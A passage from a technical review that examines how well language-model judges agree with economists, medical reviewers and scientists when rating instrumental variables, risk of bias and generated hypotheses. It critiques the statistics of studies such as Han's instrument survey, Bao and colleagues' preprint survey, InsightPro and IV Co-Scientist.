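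In the second step, Han prompted GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to act as an academic economist and score each of the 70 instruments, one at a time. Each prompt defined a valid instrument, described the research question and listed the other rated instruments from the same domain, with their denoised scores rounded to whole numbers.

The third step was calibration. For validity, a straight line fitted best, and it turned GPT-5's scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1.95, 2.34, 2.73, 3.11 and 3.50. The prompt defined a 5 as "definitely valid", but an instrument to which GPT-5 gives a 5 can expect only about 3.5 from a typical economist. (Statisticians have more general ways of correcting a judge with a small set of expert labels.)

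### How well the judge predicted the economists

On the left-out instruments, the rank correlation between GPT-5's scores and the denoised expert scores was 0.64 for validity and 0.78 for familiarity. With only 70 instruments, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 for the validity correlation.

After calibration, GPT-5's validity scores were off by an average of 0.27 points, which is small on a five-point scale. But the denoised scores hardly vary within a domain, so giving every instrument its domain's average score would have produced an error of only 0.33. GPT-5 improved on that by 0.06 points, or 18 percent. It did better on familiarity, with an error of 0.30 compared with 0.44 for the domain averages. Han is not surprised by this difference, because human experts also find validity harder to rate.

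Han calculated the correlation over all six domains together, which can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose the economists give three college instruments 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, and three smoking instruments 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4. A judge that ranks every college instrument above every smoking instrument but reverses the order within each group still has a rank correlation of 0.54 with the economists, even though it would mislead a researcher choosing among college instruments. The scores from Han's judge could easily have reflected differences between domains, because its prompt contained the scores of the other instruments in the domain. The denoising also made these differences larger relative to the differences within each domain.

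The average errors allow a rough check on the figure of 0.64. Guessing the domain average for each instrument gives an average error of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5. If both sets of errors have the same bell shape, GPT-5 explains 1 − (0.27/0.33)² = 33 percent of the variance within domains, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57. If Han computed each domain average without the instrument to be predicted, this raised the error of that guess slightly, and the correlation would be closer to 0.45. The figure of 0.64 is therefore probably somewhat inflated, but GPT-5's ratings do seem to partly reflect which instruments the economists prefer within a domain.

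### Six thousand more candidates

Han then used the judge to compare ways of searching for instruments. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, proposed candidates for the six questions under five prompting strategies. Han ran each strategy ten times per question and got 20 candidates per run, or 6,000 in total. Two strategies used role-play, one in two steps and the other in a single step. The other three were direct prompts that defined what an instrument is and asked for candidates, and one of these also asked for novel ones. GPT-5 scored all of the candidates.

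| Strategy | Average validity (calibrated) | Share novel | Share established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, two steps | 2.54 | 34% | 23% |
| Role-play, one step | 2.56 | 31% | 21% |
| Direct, two steps | 2.74 | 18% | 44% |
| Direct, one step | 2.77 | 7% | 51% |
| Direct, one step, asked for novelty | 2.80 | 9% | 41% |

Direct prompts mostly returned instruments that economists already use, and asking for novelty made little difference. Han's main conclusion is that two-step role-play finds far more instruments that are both novel and at least as valid as the benchmark. After merging near-duplicates, Han counted 60 such instruments from two-step role-play, 26 from one-step role-play, and at most 4 from any direct strategy.

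But each strategy had its own benchmark, the average validity of its established candidates, and 50 of the 60 come from two domains where that benchmark was only about 2.3. Han acknowledges that many of these instruments have modest validity and also compares the strategies against a common threshold, a raw validity score of 3 or more. Two-step role-play produced at least one novel candidate that met this threshold in 75 percent of runs, one-step role-play in 60 percent, and the direct strategies in 27 to 42 percent. A raw 3 corresponds to 2.73 on the economists' scale, so a typical economist would rate a candidate that just meets the threshold slightly below the middle.

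No economist rated any of the 6,000 candidates, so these conclusions depend on the judge working as well on them as it did on the original 70. It may not have, for two reasons. First, all 70 came from two-step role-play, so Han never tested the judge on the output of a direct prompt. Second, in the test the judge read GPT-4's explanation of each instrument, as the economists had, but for the 6,000 it read standard cards. GPT-5 had rewritten each candidate as a card, with a sentence or two on why it satisfied each of the three conditions. This sensibly hid which strategy had produced the candidate, but it also meant that GPT-5 was judging arguments it had written itself.

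OpenAI made all the models that proposed, rewrote and judged the candidates, so GPT-5 may well share some of GPT-4o's blind spots. Han recognises that different models' answers can be correlated and recommends combining models from several companies in the search. Han also hopes the survey and the judge can detect a shared bias. The survey might do so, but a judge that shares the bias is unlikely to detect it.

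Averaging over 1,200 candidates largely removes random errors but not systematic ones. If GPT-5 rates instruments as more valid simply because they appear in published papers, the direct strategies would score higher on validity for repeating those instruments. Their advantage over role-play is only about 0.2 points, which such a bias could easily produce. The finding that role-play gives more novel candidates is more reliable, because the judge was better at predicting familiarity and the differences are large.

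Han selected the candidates that the judge had rated both novel and at least a 3 for validity, merged them into 47 groups, and had GPT-5 search the web for suitable data. It found a dataset for 30 of the groups. With that data, a researcher could test whether the instrument shifts the treatment, but would still have only the judge's score for exclusion.

### How good a standard the economists are

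The economists also rated established instruments below the middle of the scale, with a benchmark of 2.63 for college attendance and 2.00 for smoking. One possible reason is that economists doubt much of what their field publishes. Another is that an instrument can be familiar because people have criticised it. Han mentions input prices, which economists proposed as instruments for estimating how labour and capital affect a factory's output, but which later papers criticised. An economist who knows this history might give input prices a 5 for familiarity and a 2 for validity.

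Weather is an established instrument for fish prices because storms keep boats in port and make fish scarce. Han used a second model to generate objections to GPT-4's candidate instruments. One objection was that bad weather can also keep customers away from the market, which Han calls a compelling argument. It does not prove that the instrument is invalid, but an instrument can evidently become established despite a serious and easily stated objection.

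Little is known about how much economists disagree over particular instruments. Han's statistical model includes a term for leniency because some experts were more lenient than others, but Han does not report how closely the nine experts agreed. Each expert rated every instrument for all six questions, which ranged from fish markets to social media, so they must have been working outside their own speciality much of the time.

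The denoised scores hide this disagreement from the judge. If half of the economists give an instrument a 5 and the other half a 1, it gets roughly the same score as one that everybody rates 3. Averaging treats a lone low score as noise, but with exclusion, the person who gave it may be the only one who knows of a direct route from the instrument to the outcome, and one such route is enough to make the instrument invalid.

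### Confounding in medical studies

Medicine has much better evidence on how often experts disagree. Reviewers who summarise the research on a treatment have to decide how far to trust each study, and many use a tool called ROBINS-I for studies without random assignment. They compare the study with the randomised trial it is meant to imitate and rate the risk of bias in seven domains, usually as low, moderate, serious or critical.

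One of the domains is confounding, and a rating of low risk comes close to accepting unconfoundedness. The rating depends partly on careful reading, for example to find out whether the researchers adjusted for age and smoking. It also requires judging whether they missed some other important common cause, which their data cannot settle.

Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, identified 171 studies that at least two published reviews had rated with ROBINS-I. The review teams gave the same rating on confounding 60.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.51). Kappa was also 0.40 for the overall risk of bias, but only 0.13 for the measurement of outcomes. Saadi and colleagues find this troubling because each published rating was probably a compromise between two reviewers,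 which should have made the ratings more stable. Lack of effort does not obviously explain the disagreement, since earlier research found that a reviewer new to the tool can need seven hours for one study. Another study they cite found that training helps.

Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) used models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families to re-rate the 171 studies. They kept only the ratings on which the human teams had agreed, and scored a model only where it gave the same answer twice. Both choices should have raised agreement, but Gemini matched the humans' overall rating for only 40 percent of the studies, and GPT for 23 percent. Although Claude gave the same answer in both runs 80 to 98 percent of the time, its agreement with the humans ranged from 14.4 to 68.5 percent.

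Wang and colleagues measured agreement with percentages and Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that works better when one rating is much more common than the others. Some of the AC1 values for Gemini are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible with the standard formula, so the percentages are safer to rely on. GPT matched the humans on at most 57.8 percent of confounding ratings, the figure for its second-best domain, because confounding was not among its best two. This is a poor result, since the comparison included only ratings on which the humans agreed with each other. An older result seemed more promising, with GPT-4 matching human reviewers on 61 percent of overall ROBINS-I ratings in *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews* (2024). The choice of studies and prompts may matter as much as the model.

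Kappas for more recent models come from other tools. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. They used the Navigation Guide, which also has a domain for confounding, and gave the model the passages that two human reviewers had judged relevant. Over eight domains, GPT-5-mini's rating exactly matched the reviewers' consensus 64.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. For Gemini-3, in January 2026, the figures were 50.7 percent and 0.16. Before conferring, the two reviewers agreed with each other 81.2 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14.

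These kappas do not show that the models were as good as the people. The consensus rating was low risk in 924 of 1,007 cases, and when almost every case gets the same rating, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero. Percent agreement has the opposite problem, because a rater who marked every case "low" without reading it would have matched the consensus 92 percent of the time, far more often than GPT-5-mini did.

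The reviewers rated the risk of bias as probably high in 25 cases. GPT-5-mini put 15 of these on the high side and 10 on the low side. If the reviewers were right, its false acceptance rate was 40 percent. It also put about 70 cases on the high side that the reviewers thought were fine. Adam and colleagues describe the models as stricter than people, and GPT-5-mini was stricter in a third of all cases, but it still missed many of the problems that the reviewers found. Running it five times and taking the majority rating hardly helped.

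The same thing happened with randomised trials, for which reviewers use a different tool, RoB 2. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, rated more trials as high-risk than human reviewers did. Yet it caught only 46 percent of the trials that the humans rated high-risk. Its median agreement (kappa) was 0.33 with a panel that Gandhi and colleagues had assembled and 0.14 with the original reviewers, so the choice of experts can more than double a judge model's measured agreement.

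Models tend to agree with experts more when the assessment form asks for facts rather than judgment. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026) compared o3, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 with human ratings. Kappa was between 0.27 and 0.39 on an older, simpler version of the risk-of-bias tool for trials, and between 0.06 and 0.13 on RoB 2. In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (2025), ChatGPT-4o, Moonshot-v1-128k and DeepSeek-V3 assessed 30 studies and matched three experts on 81 to 83 percent of the items. Unconfoundedness depends on whether a study needed to adjust for something that nobody mentions, which is much harder for a model to judge than whether the text reports an adjustment for smoking.

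### Agreement and validity

When experts disagree this much, even a judge model that was always right would not agree with them very closely. Suppose there are only two equally common ratings and each review team is right 81.5 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two such teams would agree on about 70 percent of studies and have a kappa of 0.40, the same as the figure for confounding. A flawless judge would have a kappa of 0.63 with either team. A model that reached 0.75 with one of them would have to repeat some of that team's mistakes. Training a judge to match one group of experts ever more closely can therefore make its verdicts less accurate.

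If the teams' errors are not independent, the calculation overestimates their accuracy. Reviewers who learned the same short list of common causes will overlook the same causes that are not on it, and so will a model that learned from their papers. Kappa alone does not measure how much of the agreement comes from these shared omissions.

High agreement can still be useful. A journal that already trusts a panel of economists to screen instruments could save time with a model that predicts the panel's scores, and Han's judge is a first attempt at this. But such a model predicts the panel's opinion, which can be wrong. The economists gave campus housing capacity a fairly good score as an instrument for college attendance, and GPT-5 might have predicted that score exactly. Colleges with plenty of housing may also be richer and teach better, though, which would raise their graduates' earnings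 and make the instrument invalid despite its score.

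## Agreement with scientists on generated hypotheses

Researchers also use judge models to sort untested hypotheses. Comparing the verdicts with the opinions of scientists is much quicker than waiting for experiments.

### Hypotheses from the scientists' own preprints

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers released before peer review) posted after 2023. About 68 percent were in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in the social sciences and 3 percent in chemistry. They left out arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and computing, partly because many models were trained on its papers.

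OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses from each preprint, along with the puzzle these addressed and some factual background. Then 26 language models read only the background and the puzzle, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. One puzzle was why studies disagree about how gut bacteria affect the lifespan of fruit flies. The authors hypothesized that the bacteria shorten life on a protein-rich diet and extend it on a protein-poor one. The model o4-mini proposed that the bacteria shorten life by speeding up the decline of the intestinal wall.

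Because a puzzle can reveal the authors' hypothesis, Bao and colleagues discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence too similar to it. Their similarity cutoff caught 95 percent of 20,000 deliberate paraphrases. Two annotators checked 300 of the remaining cases and judged that 92 and 82 percent gave no hint of the hypothesis's direction.

Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to take part, and 6,749 did, or 6 percent. Each received five of the models' hypotheses about their own paper, selected to be as different from each other as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 on four dimensions:

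- Novelty: how much the hypothesis adds to the background and puzzle.
- Feasibility: whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test it.
- Probability: how likely it is to be true, judged without an experiment.
- Willingness to pursue: whether the scientist would take it up in a future paper.

Participants first had to pass a test on these criteria, and many gave up at that point. Bao and colleagues also excluded anyone who did not fully remember their paper, was unhappy with what o3-mini had extracted from it, or gave identical ratings and finished in under two minutes (the average was 15 minutes). This left 25,139 complete sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

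Authors are expert but unusual raters, because they knew that the hypotheses came from AI and how their own study had turned out. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and less novel. When similarity rose by 0.1, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text, the probability rating rose by about 0.34 points and the novelty rating fell by about 0.32. This could be a bias towards familiar ideas, or the authors may have had evidence for them. Probability also mattered most for which hypotheses they wanted to pursue, with about two and a half times the weight of novelty or feasibility.

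### Scores in the upper middle of the scale

Three models from 2025 served as judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. They used the same criteria and scale as the scientists. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their rank order. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any dimension.

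A correlation of 0.35 means the judge's scores account for about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped, the 10 percent of hypotheses that the judge scores highest will have an average scientist rating only 0.6 standard deviations above the overall average. If the judge predicted the ratings perfectly, that figure would be 1.8.

The Deep Research model agreed best with the scientists, although its searches may have found the preprints themselves. Showing a judge a scientist's own hypotheses so it could imitate that scientist usually improved agreement slightly, but it reduced the Deep Research model's agreement on novelty. The judges matched the scientists most easily on probability, which is mildly encouraging because, of the four dimensions, it is the closest to judging whether a claim is plausible.

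The judges were also more lenient than the scientists, who used the whole scale and scored weak hypotheses harshly. The judges rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, and explicitly encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Calibration could not fix this, because their ratings had a correlation of 0.35 or less with the scientists', so stretching the judges' scores would mostly magnify the errors.

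In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, two of the judges rated hypotheses written by models as more novel than those written by the scientists. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' hypotheses scored slightly higher on feasibility and probability, but the differences were not statistically significant. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so it is unknown whether they would have disagreed with the judges about novelty. A general preference among judge models for machine-written text may have contributed to the higher novelty scores.

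Very few of the hypotheses in the survey were null hypotheses, meaning claims that an effect is absent. The scientists had proposed one in 0.8 percent of their papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4 percent of cases. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, no model did. An exclusion restriction is also a claim of absence, because it means that the instrument has no other route to the outcome. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well judge models assess such claims.

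### Choosing the better of two hypotheses

Some scientists rate hypotheses more generously than others, which can lower a correlation calculated across thousands of scientists. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. They set aside 5,000 pairs in which the scientist had preferred one hypothesis to the other, and counted how often a judge preferred the same one. In one version, the judge scored each hypothesis separately, and the higher-scoring one counted as its preference. In the other, the judge chose between the two directly.

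| | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1, separate scores | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate scores | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct choice | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct choice | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct choice | 59% | 61% | 61% |

Most of the results for separate scores are worse than a coin toss. The judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie cannot match the scientist's preference, so these results don't necessarily mean that the judges preferred the worse hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about novelty 53 percent of the time when it had to choose and 30 percent of the time when it scored the hypotheses separately. If it was equally accurate whenever its separate scores differed, it must have tied on about 43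 percent of the pairs.

Direct choices look much better, but they hardly change the picture. For bell-shaped scores, a correlation of r corresponds to agreement on a share of pairs equal to

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to 61 percent. The best direct choices are therefore about as good as the best correlations. (The conversion is rough, partly because Bao and colleagues left out pairs that the scientist had rated equally.) The judges' choices also changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the two hypotheses or reworded the question, so even these modest figures are somewhat unstable.

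### A judge trained on the scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. It is a reward model, which means that it gives each item a score and learns the scores from people's preferences. The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B is

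P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A has a score of 1.2 and B has 0.4, the predicted probability that the scientist prefers A is 69 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual preferences as probable as possible. Bao and colleagues added a margin that required a larger score difference when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

The model was trained only on pairs of neighbouring hypotheses in each scientist's ranking of five. The other preferences follow from these, since a scientist who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Pairs like A and C were left out because, when they were included, the model reached nearly 90 percent accuracy on its training data but less than 60 percent on new data.

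A version trained on biology preprints matched the scientists on 62 percent of new biology pairs for feasibility, 67 percent for probability and 69 percent for novelty. The social science version reached 62, 67 and 64 percent. Chemistry had much less data, and its version reached 48 percent on feasibility, lower than a model trained on all fields together.

Bao and colleagues report an average gain of 14 percentage points over the strongest baselines, but those baselines scored each hypothesis separately. The fairer comparison may be with o4-mini Deep Research choosing directly between hypotheses, which scores 3 to 8 points below the biology and social science versions of their reward model. This is still a useful gain for a small model. A reward model also gives each hypothesis a fixed score, so the order of presentation cannot affect its choice.

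The reward model learned to predict which hypotheses a particular scientist would prefer. Its prompt includes that scientist's own hypotheses, so it may have learned that scientists find hypotheses like their own probable but not novel. It did not learn one general standard for a good hypothesis. A version that Bao and colleagues trained on novelty alone picked the more feasible hypothesis only 41 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the field. The training included no information about which hypotheses were true.

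Bao and colleagues also say that the reward model agrees with scientists more often than human reviewers agree with each other. Their figure for human agreement comes from reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61 percent of the time. But these reviewers were assessing whole papers, many of them in computer science, and the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers. It is unknown how often two biologists would agree about the hypotheses in the survey, because normally only one scientist rated each.

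### Three experts and a stronger judge

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from later the same year, found much better agreement. It presents a system that generates ideas for AI research from a database of findings and open problems. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 served as judges comparing it with other systems, and three human experts scored a sample of the ideas as a check.

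The sample had 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 research areas, all generated with GPT-6 Astra. The experts did not know which system an idea came from. They scored contribution, importance, soundness, proposal quality and two kinds of novelty, one relative to the existing literature.

Averaged over the six dimensions, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. Four weaker models did less well, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. (Claude Opus 5.5 was not part of this check.)

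Soundness was the only one of the six dimensions on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. A soundness score depends on whether the key assumptions are clear, the method fits the problem and the expected results would follow. Soundness is also the dimension closest to what a judge of an untestable assumption has to assess.

Soundness scores also depend on how much detail a proposal gives. Liu and colleagues expanded short descriptions of ideas into full research plans without changing the core idea. For one version of their system, the average soundness score from GPT-6 Astra rose from 3.58 to 4.12 out of 5, while the contribution score fell from 3.35 to 3.26. Some of the increase in soundness may be justified, because the full plans may have stated assumptions that the short descriptions left out. But a judge that mainly rewards detail could easily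 accept a bad assumption if the proposal defends it at length.

### Why the two studies differ

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.35 and 0.59. With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.72. The highest figure in Bao and colleagues' survey is just below that range, and its margin of error is tiny because their sample was so large.

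Stronger judges are an obvious explanation. GPT-6 Astra is more than a year newer than the judges in the survey. Liu and colleagues also tested five models on the same 72 ideas, and the stronger models agreed more with the experts. This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of judge affects agreement, because the ideas and the experts stayed the same.

Another possibility is that Liu and colleagues compared the judges with the average of the three experts' scores, which they do not specify. Averaging removes some of each expert's idiosyncrasies and makes the scores easier to predict. If the experts have a correlation of 0.57 with each other, a judge's correlation with a typical single expert is

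correlation with the average × √((1 + 2 × 0.57) / 3)

or about 0.84 times the correlation with the average. GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 would become 0.50, and the 0.43 of Qwen3.8-27B would become 0.36, almost exactly the highest figure in the survey. On this reading, averaging explains part of the gap, and GPT-6 Astra's greater ability could explain much of the rest.

The items differed too. The survey used hypotheses of a few sentences, and the scientists knew things about them that were unavailable to any judge, including unpublished results. The 72 ideas were longer proposals in AI research, a field on which language models have a lot of information, and the experts had no inside knowledge of how they would turn out. The proposals came from six systems with different formats, which Liu and colleagues did not standardise. If the experts and the judge both gave higher scores to the more detailed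 formats, the correlation would rise even without agreement about the ideas themselves. Differences between research questions could have raised Han's correlation for instruments in a similar way.

Running GPT-6 Astra on the 25,139 sets of ratings would distinguish between most of these explanations. Until someone does this, the higher figure is good evidence about proposals in AI research, but much weaker evidence about hypotheses in biology or the social sciences. None of the six dimensions that Liu and colleagues used measures how likely an idea is to be true.

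### How little a small sample establishes

Many papers that use a judge model include a human check much smaller than either of these. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to generate medical hypotheses from chains of related papers. They recruited ten medical and scientific experts through a freelancing website and had at least three of them rate each of 15 hypotheses on a five-point scale. A language model rated the same hypotheses. The intervals in the last column of the table below come from the usual approximation for a correlation.

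| | Experts' average | Judge's average | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.88 | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.82 |
| Originality | 3.21 | 2.91 | 0.27 | −0.28 to 0.69 |
| Feasibility | 4.22 | 3.20 | 0.38 | −0.17 to 0.75 |
| Impact | 3.69 | 3.42 | 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.84 |

To get these intervals, one converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of hypotheses, and converts the two limits back to correlations. For the clarity correlation, z is 0.59 and the margin is 0.57, so the limits are 0.03 and 1.16, which convert to 0.03 and 0.82.

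Vasu and colleagues suggest that the judge may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility, since it agreed with scientists more on clarity than on feasibility. They also warn that 15 examples are very few. All four intervals include both 0.35 and 0.59, so the sample can't distinguish the poor agreement in the large survey from the good agreement that Liu and colleagues found. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1 would take about 220 hypotheses.

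Small samples also make agreement on pairwise choices uncertain. If a judge agrees with an expert on 8 out of 10 pairs, the 95 percent interval for its true agreement rate is about 49 to 94 percent, so it may be no better than chance. If it agrees on 40 out of 60, the interval is 54 to 77 percent, so it is probably better than chance but could be no better than the weaker judges in the survey. With 5,000 pairs, a result of 61 percent has an interval of only 60 to 62 percent. Small samples are even less informative if several choices involve the same hypotheses, because the errors are then correlated.

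### Lenient and strict judges

The judge in the medical study was stricter than the experts on all four dimensions, by a full point on feasibility. Not all judges of hypotheses are therefore lenient, although the large survey's evidence for leniency is far stronger than this counterexample.

Two judges can also score the same ideas very differently. When GPT-6 Astra generated ideas with the multi-agent version of InsightPro, it rated their importance 4.18 out of 5 on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 rated it 3.26. With a pass mark of 4, the average idea would pass with GPT-6 Astra and fail with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 with the experts does not show which judge has the better standard, because correlation does not measure leniency.

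### Matching experts who disagree

Liu and colleagues treat it as support for using a judge if the judge agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with one another. This standard is harder to meet when the experts agree more. Suppose that each expert's score combines a shared opinion with independent noise, and that any two experts' scores have a correlation of r. If a judge's correlation with the shared opinion is q, its correlation with a single expert is q × √r. This matches the correlation between two experts when q reaches √r.

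The more experts disagree, the less closely a judge has to match their shared opinion to agree with them as well as they agree with each other. With a correlation between experts of r = 0.57, the judge needs a correlation of 0.75 with the shared opinion. It would need 0.58 if r were 0.34, which roughly corresponds to the 61 percent agreement between conference reviewers, and only 0.32 if r were 0.10.

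Vasu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on another task: deciding whether one medical paper depended on another, was inspired by it or was irrelevant to it. On a sample of 50 papers, the model agreed more with three experts (average kappa 0.43) than the experts did with each other (0.37), yet it gave the same answer as an individual expert only 63 percent of the time.

Experts may also agree partly because they share a bias. If they tend to give longer proposals higher scores and agree on little else, a program that only counted words might pass the test.

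The three experts in the InsightPro study agreed with each other least on soundness. Their level of agreement should therefore have been easiest to match on that dimension, but it was the only one on which GPT-6 Astra failed to match it.

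## Tests with discredited instruments and planted flaws

Expert opinion is an unreliable standard, so some researchers test judge models on cases with a known defect. They use an instrument that the field now rejects, or they plant a flaw in a sound study. The judge's detection rate is the share of defects it flags, and the defects it misses are false acceptances. A judge that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate, so a proper test also includes sound cases and counts false alarms, but many published tests do not.

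### A proposer and two critics

In Sheth and colleagues' system, IV Co-Scientist, a language model playing an economist lists five candidate instruments for a given treatment and outcome. In a separate prompt, it lists five common causes of the treatment and outcome. One critic then judges whether each candidate satisfies exclusion, and another judges independence by comparing the candidate with the five common causes. The system keeps a candidate only if both critics judge it valid.

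The independence critic is therefore only as thorough as the list of common causes. In a trial with GPT-4o, Sheth and colleagues found that one listed cause was too few for a meaningful check, while ten made the critic reject plausible instruments. The prompts for both critics end with the answer format "Answer = [Valid]" and give no example of a rejection, which may bias the models towards accepting instruments.

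Sheth and colleagues took five instruments that they considered discredited. For each one, they asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, o3-mini, QwQ and two sizes of Llama 3.1) to propose instruments for the original research question. They then slipped the discredited instrument into the list that went to the critics.

| Treatment and outcome | Discredited instrument | Models that proposed it | Critic entries equal to 1 |
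|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and conflict | Rainfall | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Body mass and blood pressure | Genetic variants | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Church attendance and crime | Rainy days | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Turnout and parties' vote shares | Rainfall | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Protests and prices | Rainfall | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The models proposed the discredited instrument in 21 of the 25 cases. The published table is ambiguous about how often the critics caught it. Arrows in its headings mark lower values as better, so a 1 would be a failure and the critics would have caught the instrument in 16 cases. But according to the caption, the critic column shows when the critic "successfully picks an invalid IV", which suggests that a 1 is a success and they caught it in nine.

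The paper's text supports the reading indicated by the arrows. It says Llama 3.1 8B proposed few flawed instruments but its critic missed them, and the model has 1s for two of the three instruments it had not proposed. The text also credits the critics with often rejecting GPT-4o's flawed suggestions, and GPT-4o has a single 1. On this reading, the false acceptance rate was 36 percent, slightly higher than the 30 percent in the earlier screening example.

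That figure rests on only five instruments, four of which are rainfall. The other is Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited genetic variants as instruments. Some variants, but perhaps not all, affect blood pressure by routes other than body mass, so accepting the method in general isn't clearly a mistake. With Mendelian randomization excluded, the critics accepted 6 of 20.

Sheth and colleagues did not add sound instruments to the list, so the test does not measure how often the critics wrongly reject them. A separate test gives a rough idea by having the whole system come up with instruments that the literature accepts, for questions such as how military service affects earnings. Another model then rated how closely the candidates that survived both critics matched the accepted ones. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across five questions, so its critics evidently don't reject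 everything.

### Reasoning or memory

A critic may reject rainfall by reasoning that rain affects conflict in ways other than through growth, or by repeating published criticism from its training data. Sarsons's article appeared in 2015, long before any of these models. In the conflict study, the most famous case, four of the five critics rejected rainfall as an instrument for growth. They rejected the other four instruments in 12 of 20 judgments. The difference could be due to memory or chance.

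In that case, the four models that rejected rainfall when acting as critics had all just proposed it as an instrument. They may have recalled papers that use rainfall when asked for instruments, and papers that criticize it when asked about exclusion. This pattern doesn't rule out reasoning, though, because people also overlook objections to their own ideas until someone asks for them.

The best evidence that the system relies on memory comes from an economist whom Sheth and colleagues asked to review its output. The economist found the critics' reasoning and the lists of common causes generally sound. But the accepted instruments often seemed no more valid than the rejected ones. They were broad and little debated, while the rejected ones were more specific and often had known critiques.

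Among instruments for the effect of national income on health, GPT-4o's critics rejected the death rates of early colonial settlers, a famous and much disputed instrument for economic development. They accepted global commodity prices, even though these include food prices, which can affect health directly through what people eat. This is only one reviewer's impression, but it is what one would expect if the critics penalise instruments for having been studied.

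### Estimates that agree more than random ones

Sheth and colleagues also ran the system on new questions with no verdict in the literature. They estimated each effect with two instruments that the critics had accepted, then measured the gap between the estimates. Their consistency score divides this gap by the gap for randomly chosen variables from the same database, so a score below 1 means that the proposed instruments agree more closely than random ones.

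The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.58 across the five models and five questions. For GPT-4o, Sheth and colleagues also compared the scores with those of 2,000 random pairs. Only two of the five p-values were below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.033 for sanitation and child mortality and 0.048 for income and carbon emissions. The other three were 0.051 for poverty and cholesterol, 0.061 for female literacy and number of children, and 0.072 for national income and health.

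Random variables are also a weak comparison, because agreement between instruments depends on how strongly they are related to the treatment. In the database, national income and health have a correlation of 0.90. With both measured in standard deviations, an instrument with a correlation of 0.8 with income must give an estimated effect between 0.57 and 1.23, whether or not it is valid. An instrument with a correlation of 0.1 could give anything from −3.4 to 5.2. Arithmetic alone therefore tends to make two stronger instruments agree more closely than two weaker ones.

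A fairer baseline would use random variables that are as strongly related to the treatment as the proposed instruments. Even then, instruments that share a flaw would give similar estimates. The score might help find a bad instrument among good ones, but it is little evidence of whether the critics were right to accept a pair.

### Planting flaws in a difference-in-differences study

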